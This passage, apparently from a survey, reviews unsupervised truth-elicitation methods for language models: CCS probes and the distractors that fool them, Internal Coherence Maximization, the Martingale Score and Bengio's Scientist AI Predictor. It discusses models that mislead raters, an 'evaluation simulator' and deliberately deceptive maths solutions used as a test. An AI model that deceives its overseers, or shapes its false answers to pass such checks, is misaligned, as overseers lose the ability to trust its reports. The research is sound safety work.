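A second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on those questions reverses the probe's verdicts on them but leaves the loss unchanged. The theorem requires a small correction to the original loss, which favors outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Under the original loss, reversing outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 changes the loss from 0.05 to 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues' corrected version also favors outputs near 1, so both pairs have a loss of 0.02.

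CCS thus fails condition 1 for an ideal truth loss because it allows ties between probes that may disagree about everything. This failure is far more extensive than the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator, since those two reporters agree on every question that people can judge.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations can compute only features that the model represents in a suitable form, and training is likely to favour the most prominent of these features. If truth were always the most prominent, CCS would work despite the ties. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what happens when another feature is more prominent.

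In one experiment, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, read film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. Probes trained without labels classified the reviews well until a randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed", was added after each statement. Their accuracy then fell to 50%, and many CCS probes separated the prompts perfectly by the added word.

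Both texts of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them equal outputs and have a high loss. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) offers an explanation of how a probe can still rely on that word. Models seem to represent some combinations of features separately, including whether exactly one of two features is present. A probe can use this to give a high output to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed", and a low output to the other two combinations. Its outputs for each pair then add up to 1, as the loss requires, but the added word alone determines which text gets the high output.

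Real prompts rarely end in random words, but they often contain opinions. In the next experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may have done so without representing Alice as a person who holds beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the two sentiment words in the text match. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, a similar effect appeared only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

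Farquhar and colleagues also tried leaving Alice's opinion unstated. In the examples at the start of the prompt, she answered incorrectly whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. This finding is less secure than the others because PCA was mostly unaffected, T5-FLAN-XXL did not show the effect, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models. They also found that stated opinions had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues reported.

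Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported all fifty of their runs. Keeping the lowest-loss probe would remove probes that had failed to train properly, but it would not reliably remove those that had learned the added word because, by the theorems, those probes can have a loss as low as a correct probe's. Levinstein and Herrmann likewise argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth.

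### Attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before training the probe. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair. One text is true and the other false, so truth should roughly cancel out, leaving what the texts share, such as a final "Banana". They then use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages, and normalise each group separately. Within the "Banana" group, every "Yes" text has the same combination of answer and added word, so subtracting the group's average removes that combination. The table shows the accuracy of probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model.

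| Test | CCS | CCS, clustered | PCA | PCA, clustered | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Tricky claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Tricky claims, careful professor | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Clustering helps CCS a great deal with the planted distractors, although the labelled probe remains well ahead. It makes no real difference in the last two rows, which concern claims that often involve common misconceptions. These rows differ only by an introduction in which a Professor Smith is told to research each claim carefully and avoid popular myths. The introduction contains no information about the claims, yet it raises the accuracy of CCS by about ten points. The labelled probe scores 81% with or without the introduction, so the relevant information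 seems to be in the activations under both prompts. Laurito and colleagues say their method does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

Clustering can remove a distractor only if the distractor shows up in the average of a pair. A distractor that reverses between the two texts, as truth does, cancels out of that average, so clustering does not remove it. A character's belief about the answer could be such a distractor, since a character who rejects the "Yes" text will accept the "No" text.

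EleutherAI's team added the requirement that a probe give similar scores to paraphrases of the same statement. Their method, VINC-S, combines this with terms for variation between statements, negation consistency and, where available, labels. They tested it on the twelve "quirky" models, which give wrong answers when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. They trained the probes on easy questions in truthful contexts, then tested whether the probes could identify true answers to harder questions in Bob's contexts.

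The team describes this work as largely unsuccessful. Averaged over all layers of the models, the best versions reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for using only the labelled examples and 0.611 for a PCA method similar to the one by Burns and colleagues. The negation term lowered performance across the layers overall, and all of the best versions left it out. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at most. The differences are small, and the contrast pairs were unlike what the models had trained on, so the experiment is weak evidence against the negation rule in general. But it was a more relevant test than most because the models' answers in Bob's contexts were deliberately unreliable. The extra constraints barely helped in this test.

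Recent work has used consistency for checking probes as well as for training them. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, gave CCS probes both a statement and an opposing one, each followed by "Yes" and by "No". They then calculated a contradiction index,

p(A, Yes) × p(B, Yes) + p(A, No) × p(B, No),

where A and B are the opposing statements. If a probe gives 0.85 to A and 0.88 to B, and the complements to the "No" versions, the index is about 0.77, a strong contradiction. Scores of 0.92 and 0.14 give about 0.20. A developer can calculate the index without knowing which statement is true, and a high value is a good reason to distrust the probe.

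Across 16 models, Sadiekh and colleagues found large differences between models and between layers. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" worsened the scores of models that had separated the opposing statements well, which suggests that those probes had been responding to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra word. However, the statements came from pairs of harmful and harmless claims, many of them about social groups. A probe could do well on them by detecting which claims are offensive, so a low index does not show that it detects truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that whether a labelled probe still works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

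*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) adds constraints that go beyond negation. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a probe judges whether each is right. The probe should give the same verdict to solutions that reach the same final answer, even if their reasoning differs, and it should not accept two conflicting answers. If exactly one of four different answers is right, only 4 of the 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of verdicts remain. These constraints rule out many bad probes, but they do not indicate which of the four answers is right.

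### Whether more constraints could single out truth

Logical constraints alone cannot determine which claims about how the world happens to be are true. Take the claims "the diamond is in the vault", "the camera works" and "the diamond is in the vault and the camera works". There are eight ways to label three claims true or false, and logic allows four of them, one for each combination of diamond and camera. Adding rules about "or" and "if" cannot reduce the four to one, because each describes a possible situation. With 20 unrelated claims, there are more than a million consistent sets of answers. The laws of probability don't help either, because they allow a person to be certain of any of these situations.

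Extra constraints can still remove some of the ties. For example, the rule for "and" excludes a probe that reverses every verdict. In mathematics, logical rules can even prove that a particular statement is true. But where a developer can carry out the necessary steps, a proof checker such as Lean already provides a reward with a much stronger guarantee.

The hope for CCS was that a network represents only a few of the possible sets of answers, and that truth is one of them. Farquhar and colleagues quote Burns's suggestion that researchers could list all the truth-like features in a model and identify the one that represents its knowledge, but they doubt that the list would be short. A model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be roughly as consistent as the truth. Farquhar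 and colleagues expect future methods with more constraints to avoid distractors like "Banana" but still find the beliefs of simulated people.

People contradict themselves, so enough consistency constraints might rule out a probe that predicts what real people believe. But a probe could satisfy those constraints by predicting the beliefs of an imaginary person who shares people's factual mistakes and reasons about them consistently. Requiring consistency across whole sets of answers, rather than pairs, makes such a person harder to simulate, but a probe that succeeded would still repeat the mistakes.

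Logical constraints can also conflict with honesty. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. These answers do not prove that the model has contradictory beliefs, since it may have mishandled the word "not". But if a model's beliefs are inconsistent, a probe that satisfies every logical rule must misreport some of them. This could be an improvement for a developer who wants true answers, but it is an error for one who wants to know what the model believes.

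A more promising approach is to use consistency to narrow the candidate predictors, then use labels to choose among them. If a million candidates disagreed at random on half of all questions, each labelled question would eliminate about half of those remaining, and 20 labels could be enough. *3 challenges and 2 hopes* describes tests of two versions of this idea. In one, researchers find candidates on hard questions and select one using labels for easy questions. In the other, they train on both kinds of question with a combined loss. Both versions only partly overcame the difficulties.

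The calculation underestimates how hard it is to eliminate the candidate that matters most, the evaluation simulator. The simulator's errors are not random, and even a million labels on questions that people judge correctly would not eliminate it.

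## Losses built on agreement among a model's answers

Logical rules connect a claim to only a few others, such as its negation. A language model has learned many looser connections. If someone writes that the Earth is flat, for example, the model can predict what they will write about the moon landings. A developer could use these connections to label a whole set of claims at once, by searching for the labels that fit together best according to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses no human labels.

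### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

ICM starts with a base model, which has been through pretraining only, and a list of unlabelled claims. Base models continue whatever pattern they find in the prompt. Suppose 100 claims have provisional labels of "true" or "false". To score one label, the program puts the other 99 claims and their labels in the prompt, adds the remaining claim, and records the probability the model gives to its label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

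mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The total is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises.

The pattern can be trivial, however. If every label is "true", each one is easy to predict from the rest. ICM therefore subtracts the number of pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to one mathematics problem cannot both be right. The full score is

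U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α is usually between 20 and 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. The rule against contradictions leaves four possible labellings. The model's concept of harmlessness links honesty with correct code, which leaves one labelling that marks both of the first two statements true and one that marks both false. The model assigns a higher probability to the former because it has learned what "harmless" means. Unlike CCS, ICM can use the wording of the task to decide which label means "true".

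There are too many ways to label 2,560 claims to try them all, so the search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the model's most probable label, repairs any contradictions, and recalculates U. It keeps the change if U has risen, and if U has fallen by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that starts at 10 and declines. A change that lowers U by 5 is kept 61% of the time at T = 10, but less than 1% of the time at T = 1. Accepting some of these changes early on helps the search recover from a bad start.

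Finally, the developer puts the labelled claims in a prompt as examples or fine-tunes the base model (trains it further) on them. The model can then judge new claims.

### Results and known failures

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy on new examples. The first column of results comes from training on the dataset's own labels, and the third from training on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

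| Task | Dataset labels | ICM | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

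With no examples in the prompt, the base models scored 48%, 60% and 50% on the first three tasks. ICM beat the dataset labels on Alpaca, where one annotator chose each training label and four voted on each test label. People asked to guess the bloggers' gender were right only 60% of the time, so on that task ICM elicited an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained the assistant with that reward model. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which an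 assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. But another Anthropic reward model graded the replies in both experiments, so the results show that the replies matched Anthropic's preferences and give little evidence of whether they were true.

ICM fails when the model does not already associate the task with the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. ICM also has difficulty with long inputs, because all the labelled examples must fit in one prompt. For the Claude assistant, the researchers addressed this by splitting the data into parts, fine-tuning on all parts but one, and using the fine-tuned model to relabel the part left out.

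As a check, Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models given these labels as examples did considerably worse than models given ICM's. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, that agreement makes the labels more useful as examples, but it also means that ICM's mistakes follow a pattern, which a model trained on them can learn.

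### Simpler methods that do almost as well

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. They first put two examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones, depending on the dataset, presumably because the base models mainly needed to see what the task was.

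They then tried bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims and those labels become the examples in its next prompt. Two rounds of this, combined with the rules against contradiction, closed 83–100% of the gap. A researcher who mentored follow-up work writes in the forum thread *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* that he has become more sceptical that mutual predictability is essential. The experiments show that ICM's elaborate search is mostly unnecessary, but agreement may still matter, because bootstrapping also chooses each label for its fit with others and so tends to raise mutual predictability without measuring it.

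Three further findings weaken the original results:

- On TruthfulQA, the contradiction rule used the answer key. It required answers to a question to share a label whenever their correct labels were the same. One question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and the rule grouped London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg together. They cannot all be the biggest, so the model could work out that all four answers were false.
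- Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's performance with the published code, although Wen and colleagues confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples.
- When the training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by some 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to near chance. (Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size.)

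The last finding suggests that training for agreement brings out information already in the model, while training on a large set of correct labels also adds new information.

### A false picture that fits together equally well

Agreement among a model's answers cannot guarantee that they are true. For example, a model might be trained on astronomy books from the early 1600s, some by Copernicans, who hold that the Earth spins and circles the Sun, and others by geocentrists, who hold that the Earth stands still while the Sun and stars circle it. The model has to answer whether the Earth circles the Sun, whether the Sun circles the Earth, whether the Earth spins, and whether the stars circle the Earth. The contradiction rules forbid answering "yes" to both of the first two questions or to both of the last two. The Copernican answers (yes, no, yes, no) and the geocentric answers (no, yes, no,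 yes) both satisfy these rules.

Suppose each writer gives his school's answer to any question with probability 0.95. Given three Copernican answers, the model infers that the writer is almost certainly a Copernican and gives the fourth Copernican answer a probability of about 0.95. The mutual predictability of the set is then 4 × ln 0.95 ≈ −0.21. The set of geocentric answers gets the same score.

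| Set of answers | Mutual predictability, schools equally common | Mutual predictability, 90% geocentrists | Joint probability, 90% geocentrists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernican | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| Geocentric | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.73 |
| Copernican, but with "no" to the first question | −3.29 | −4.22 | 0.004 |

The score heavily penalises the mixed set but leaves the true and false pictures tied, so it fails condition 1 for an ideal truth loss. The tie remains even if nine writers in ten are geocentrists, because three answers identify a writer's school, however rare it is. The last column gives the probability of all four answers together, which does depend on how common each school is. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) calls the logarithm of this probability coherence and argues that several self-improvement methods maximise it, exactly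 or approximately. In this example, coherence favours the geocentric answers, which are nine times as probable as the true ones only because more books contain them.

A checked fact could break the tie. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full cycle of phases, which Ptolemy's geocentric system ruled out. If the two schools divide on this question as they do on the others, and the developer adds it with the correct label, the Copernican set now scores −0.26 and the geocentric set −3.21.

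But the check only rules out pictures that get the checked fact wrong. In Tycho Brahe's system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. This system predicts the same phases of Venus as the Copernican one, so a third school of writers who followed Tycho would still tie with the Copernicans. An evaluation simulator would also pass such checks.

Coherence can also conflict with honesty. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and another sauce for burgers, and between ketchup and another sauce for fries. The most probable pair is mayonnaise for both, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.175 for any other pair people choose. But when each food is considered alone, mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 0.35, against 0.3 for mayonnaise. If an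 honest model gives its most probable answer to each question, maximising coherence would make it answer both dishonestly.

### Why agreement helps anyway, and when it stops helping

Qiu and colleagues argue that the information about which answers are right comes from pretraining. If the pattern the model has learned of which answers go together is close to the pattern in the correct answers, searching for coherent sets of answers will tend to find correct ones. They prove that, among methods that favour answers with a short description, using the prior closest to the real source of answers maximises a lower bound on accuracy in the worst case. They add that this doesn't make it the best method in practice.

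In one experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a Llama model with one billion parameters repeatedly rewrote its answers to 100 mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy began at 24.9%. Peak accuracy in each run averaged 45.9% and usually came around round 20, but by round 40 accuracy had fallen to 35.6%. The researchers recommend stopping early, but it is hard to know when to stop without correct labels.

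They also used coherence to look for deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and, when told to, convincing wrong ones. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters rated the deceptive solutions as more probable than the honest ones when it read them one at a time. The honest solutions ranked higher when the measure was how much the solutions in each related group supported one another. This is encouraging, because the judge was far too weak to check the mathematics. However, nothing rewarded GPT-5 for making its false solutions agree with one another, and training a model against this score would reward it for doing so.

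*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive stress test of these methods. It tested CCS, other probes, and bootstrapping as a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM. The main finding is that these methods tend to pick up whichever feature is most prominent to the model. When a character in the prompt endorsed a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

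Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct. The labels from almost every method, including bootstrapping, matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In an informal replication in the forum thread, ICM also sorted everyday moral dilemmas by a coherent distinction that nobody had asked for. According to the model's own explanation, its labels separated restraint from assertive risk-taking.

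Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the value judgments as on the mathematics. In another test, the methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on commands that were at least 99% safe. No method that relied on those commands had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Developers would use unsupervised methods mainly where they have no labels, so Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

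### Whether changes of mind are predictable

Another way to measure agreement is to compare what a model believes before and after it reasons about a question. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 and is about to read a report that will move her to either 0.9 or 0.3. If she is consistent, she must give the move to 0.9 a probability of 2/3, because 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.7. Otherwise, she should already have changed her forecast. Statisticians call this the martingale property, which means that when someone updates honestly on evidence, the expected change in their belief is zero, whatever belief they start with.

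He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test that needs no correct answers. A judge model reads a model's reasoning and estimates its belief before and after each step as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers then fit the line

change in belief = β₁ × prior belief + β₀

across many questions. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A slope of 0.1 means that two beliefs which start at 0.3 and 0.8 will on average move another 0.05 apart, so the model is becoming more convinced of whatever it already leaned towards.

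He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Random errors in the judge's estimates of prior beliefs are unlikely to explain this, because they would push the slope down. When the judge happens to overestimate a prior belief, the belief seems to fall afterwards even if it hasn't changed.

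In forecasting, larger slopes went with less accurate predictions, as measured by the Brier score. He et al. could not show the same for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. They suggest training on the slope as a future experiment, but it would make a poor truth loss by itself because a model that never changes its mind has a slope of exactly zero, whether its beliefs are true or false.

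### Seven failures of truth-seeking

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, combines such tests into a wider study. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge, through reasoning, the beliefs it acquired in training. For example, a hypothetical chatbot of 1543, trained on church texts, would be honest but not truth-seeking if it rejected Copernicus because the Pope did and believed what it said. Since it is hard to say in general when a model should revise a belief, the post identifies seven ways of failing to seek the truth and tries to measure each.

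| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | AI judge |
| Avoiding offence at the expense of evidence | AI judge |
| Repeating common wisdom instead of finding new ideas | AI judge |
| Confirmation bias | Martingale Score |
| Sycophancy within the model's reasoning | Loss of accuracy when a user backs a false answer without giving reasons |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model predicts an answer from the model's other answers |
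| Claims too vague to test | How much an answer helps another model predict the results of web searches |

The first six measures showed some promise. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings, though it is unclear from the post whether the correlation would hold if a model were trained against the judge. The measure of vagueness failed because predictor models disagreed with each other and its scores did not correlate with LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots based on which replies people prefer. Consistency did correlate with that ranking, but this is better evidence that people like consistent models than that consistent models are right.

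The post also extends bootstrapping from yes-or-no labels to written answers. The model first answers a set of questions separately, then repeatedly rewrites each answer with all the others in its prompt. This mainly reduced the model's tendency to avoid offence, and more rounds seemed to help further.

Improvement on one measure rarely carried over to others. About half the tests of transfer showed no benefit or made the model worse, and none improved accuracy on forecasting questions. Transfer was significant in only two cases, each within a single subject: training for consistency reduced confusion on conceptual questions, and training for accuracy increased consistency on forecasting questions. There was also no correlation between how much a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) helped with forecasting and how much it helped with paper reviews.

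One exception was a method that rewarded the model for the share of considerations in a human-written answer that its own answer also mentioned, without penalising additional ones or a different conclusion. This produced large gains on other subjects and measures. The trained model seemed better at thinking of considerations but not obviously better at weighing them. Training it next on the Brier score, which should have taught it to weigh them, worked poorly.

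The post concludes that truth-seeking is a cluster of separate qualities, and it recommends a range of measures and training methods. This finding undermines the hope that the partial measures all reflect a single disposition, so that training on a convenient one would improve the rest. If the measures reflect separate qualities, a developer who adds them into one loss must decide how much each should count, and a low total could still hide a serious failure on one of them. The finding does not rule out an ideal truth loss, because a loss that could recognise every false answer would penalise any of the seven failures that led to one. The post calls its results preliminary, and noisy measures could have hidden some real transfer.

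The results on forecasting, where the correct answers eventually become known, nevertheless fit the astronomy example. Training for accuracy made the models both more accurate and more consistent, while none of the other training signals, including consistency, improved accuracy.

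## Predictors that treat truth as a hidden variable

Searching for agreement among a model's answers cannot separate the truth from what many writers consistently say, because the model learned both from the same text. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and twelve colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. The system's central component, the Predictor, would treat a text only as evidence that somebody wrote it. Whether the text is true would be a separate hidden variable, to which the Predictor would assign a probability.

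### Claims and established facts

Before training, a program would convert every document into statements and mark each as a communication act or a factual observation. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date. A factual observation records a directly measured value, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. The program would mark a statement as a communication act unless there was a strong reason not to. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio treats even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

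Conversion replaces a possibly false statement with a true statement about who said it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that although "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, it is true that Ptolemy wrote this. Conversion also handles text that is neither true nor false, such as a greeting, and moral claims, whose status philosophers dispute. For example, "Agent A said that torture is wrong" is true or false regardless of one's views on ethics.

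Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. Next-word training would push a model towards saying the same. With marked data, they argue, the extra pages would mainly teach the model about the people who make the claim.

### Two sources that disagree

Suppose a newspaper reports that a bridge closed on 3 March, while a blog says it stayed open. The newspaper is right about such things 90% of the time and the blog 60%. Before reading either, the Predictor gives the closure a probability of 0.5.

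If the bridge closed, the chance of getting these two reports is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it stayed open, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it closed is

(0.5 × 0.36) / (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.06) = 0.18 / 0.21 ≈ 0.86.

The table shows what happens as more blogs say "open". The second column assumes a next-word predictor that ignores the source and matches how often each version appears.

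| Reports | Next-word probability of "closed" | Probability it closed, blogs independent | Probability it closed, blogs copied one original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against 1 blog | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Newspaper against 5 blogs | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Newspaper against 10 blogs | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Marking claims as claims is therefore not enough to protect the Predictor from a flood of false pages. If it counts ten copies as ten independent reports, it will favor the blogs' claim. It has to infer how the reports came about, so Bengio and colleagues want it to learn causal models, which describe what causes what.

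It also has to infer how reliable each source is. If measurements have settled 20 of the newspaper's earlier claims and 18 were right, it can estimate that the newspaper is right about 90% of the time. But without any established facts, the reports would fit equally well if every claim had the opposite truth value, with the newspaper right 10% of the time and the blog 40%. The probability that the bridge closed would then be 0.14. Ruling this out requires either some established facts or a prior assumption that people are right more often than wrong.

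### A loss with the posterior as its minimum

Such a calculation gives a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting assumption (the prior) and the data. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss, J, that is zero when the Predictor's answer to every query equals the posterior, and positive otherwise, but they do not construct J.

For small problems, statisticians already have a loss with the right minimum. If q is the Predictor's probability that the bridge closed, the loss is

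q ln(q/0.18) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.03).

In the example above, the joint probability of the two reports and a closed bridge is 0.18, and that of the two reports and an open bridge is 0.03. The loss is 1.92 at q = 0.5, 1.56 at 0.86, 1.61 at 0.95 and 1.71 at 1, and its only minimum is at the posterior. Developers can calculate the loss without knowing whether the bridge closed.

The loss has to hold the prior fixed as well as reward a good explanation of the data. Suppose training instead adjusted the prior probability of closure, p, to make the two reports as likely as possible. Their probability is 0.36p + 0.06(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so the Predictor would become certain of the closure because of one newspaper report.

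In the bridge example, this loss satisfies the first two conditions for an ideal truth loss, with honesty as the target, but only because the example supplied the prior and the reliabilities. Scientist AI would need a prior over every causal model that people can express in language, mathematics or code, with shorter descriptions getting more weight. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exact posterior is generally impossible to compute, and they make formal accuracy claims only in the limit of infinite data and computation. They also accept that the posterior can be mistaken if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient, in which case the Predictor would be honest but not truthful.

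### Asking about an unobserved fact

To find out whether the bridge closed on 3 March, a user would submit "the bridge closed on 3 March" in the form reserved for facts. If the user submitted the same sentence in the form reserved for claims, the predictor would return the probability that somebody would say it, which Bengio compares to the output of an ordinary language model.

Outside mathematics and science, the training data would contain few established facts, so the Predictor might handle the factual form badly there. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes hidden statements that could account for a record. Whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer must propose the statement "the claim is true", perhaps along with statements about the author's motives. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these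 probabilities according to how well the statements explain the record.

The Explainer also helps at question time. Suppose it proposes that the river flooded on 3 March. If the Predictor gives the flood a probability of 0.8, and closure a probability of 0.95 with a flood and 0.5 without one, the answer is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

The system would average over several sets of proposed statements and could show these statements to the user. If a stated explanation did not support the answer, the probabilities would be inconsistent with one another, and J would penalise this.

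Bengio suggests reading the output as "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on how close the probability is to 1 or 0. He claims that, with enough data and computation, people could trust a confident "true" or "false", although the system might answer "unknown" to questions it could have settled. He considers this enough for safety, because a developer can refuse any action that the system does not confidently classify as safe. For uncertain events such as future harm, the user would ask whether the posterior probability lies in a given range, such as 0.9 to 0.95, since that question has a definite answer.

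In the formal version, the Predictor fails if, for example, it assigns a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on almost all the queries it will receive, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption.

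### Keeping consequences out of training

Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its answers. This removes the incentive that led models to mislead human raters, because the loss doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of an answer.

It also changes how the system handles predictions that affect their own outcome. Suppose that publishing a probability r that a bank will fail raises the real probability to 0.1 + 0.8r. Only a forecast of 0.5 would remain correct once published. The Predictor would answer what-if questions about each possible forecast, and a separate program would look for one that stays correct. If several did, the program would choose among them by written rules that people can audit.

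A network could still become dangerous by accident during training. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained networks with similar losses, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To suggest how small R might be, they imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and would cause severe harm only if it wrongly approved 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

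They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for an evaluation simulator, because the simulator follows a single rule and misses every harm that its evaluator would miss, so ten thousand such errors could be almost as likely as one. They also say that nobody has yet formally shown that R is small in any specific scenario.

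### Who decides what is established

The designers of the conversion program decide which statements to mark as facts. If they mistakenly marked the blog's statement as a fact, the probability that the bridge closed would fall from 0.86 to exactly 0, and no number of later witnesses could raise it. The Predictor would also learn to treat the newspaper as less reliable.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the program should treat data as communication acts by default, check its data quality, and allow for occasional errors by being more uncertain. A cautious designer could also record that a thermometer displayed 21°C rather than that the room was at 21°C. In the vault, the established fact would be that the camera produced a certain image, and the presence of the diamond would remain a hidden variable.

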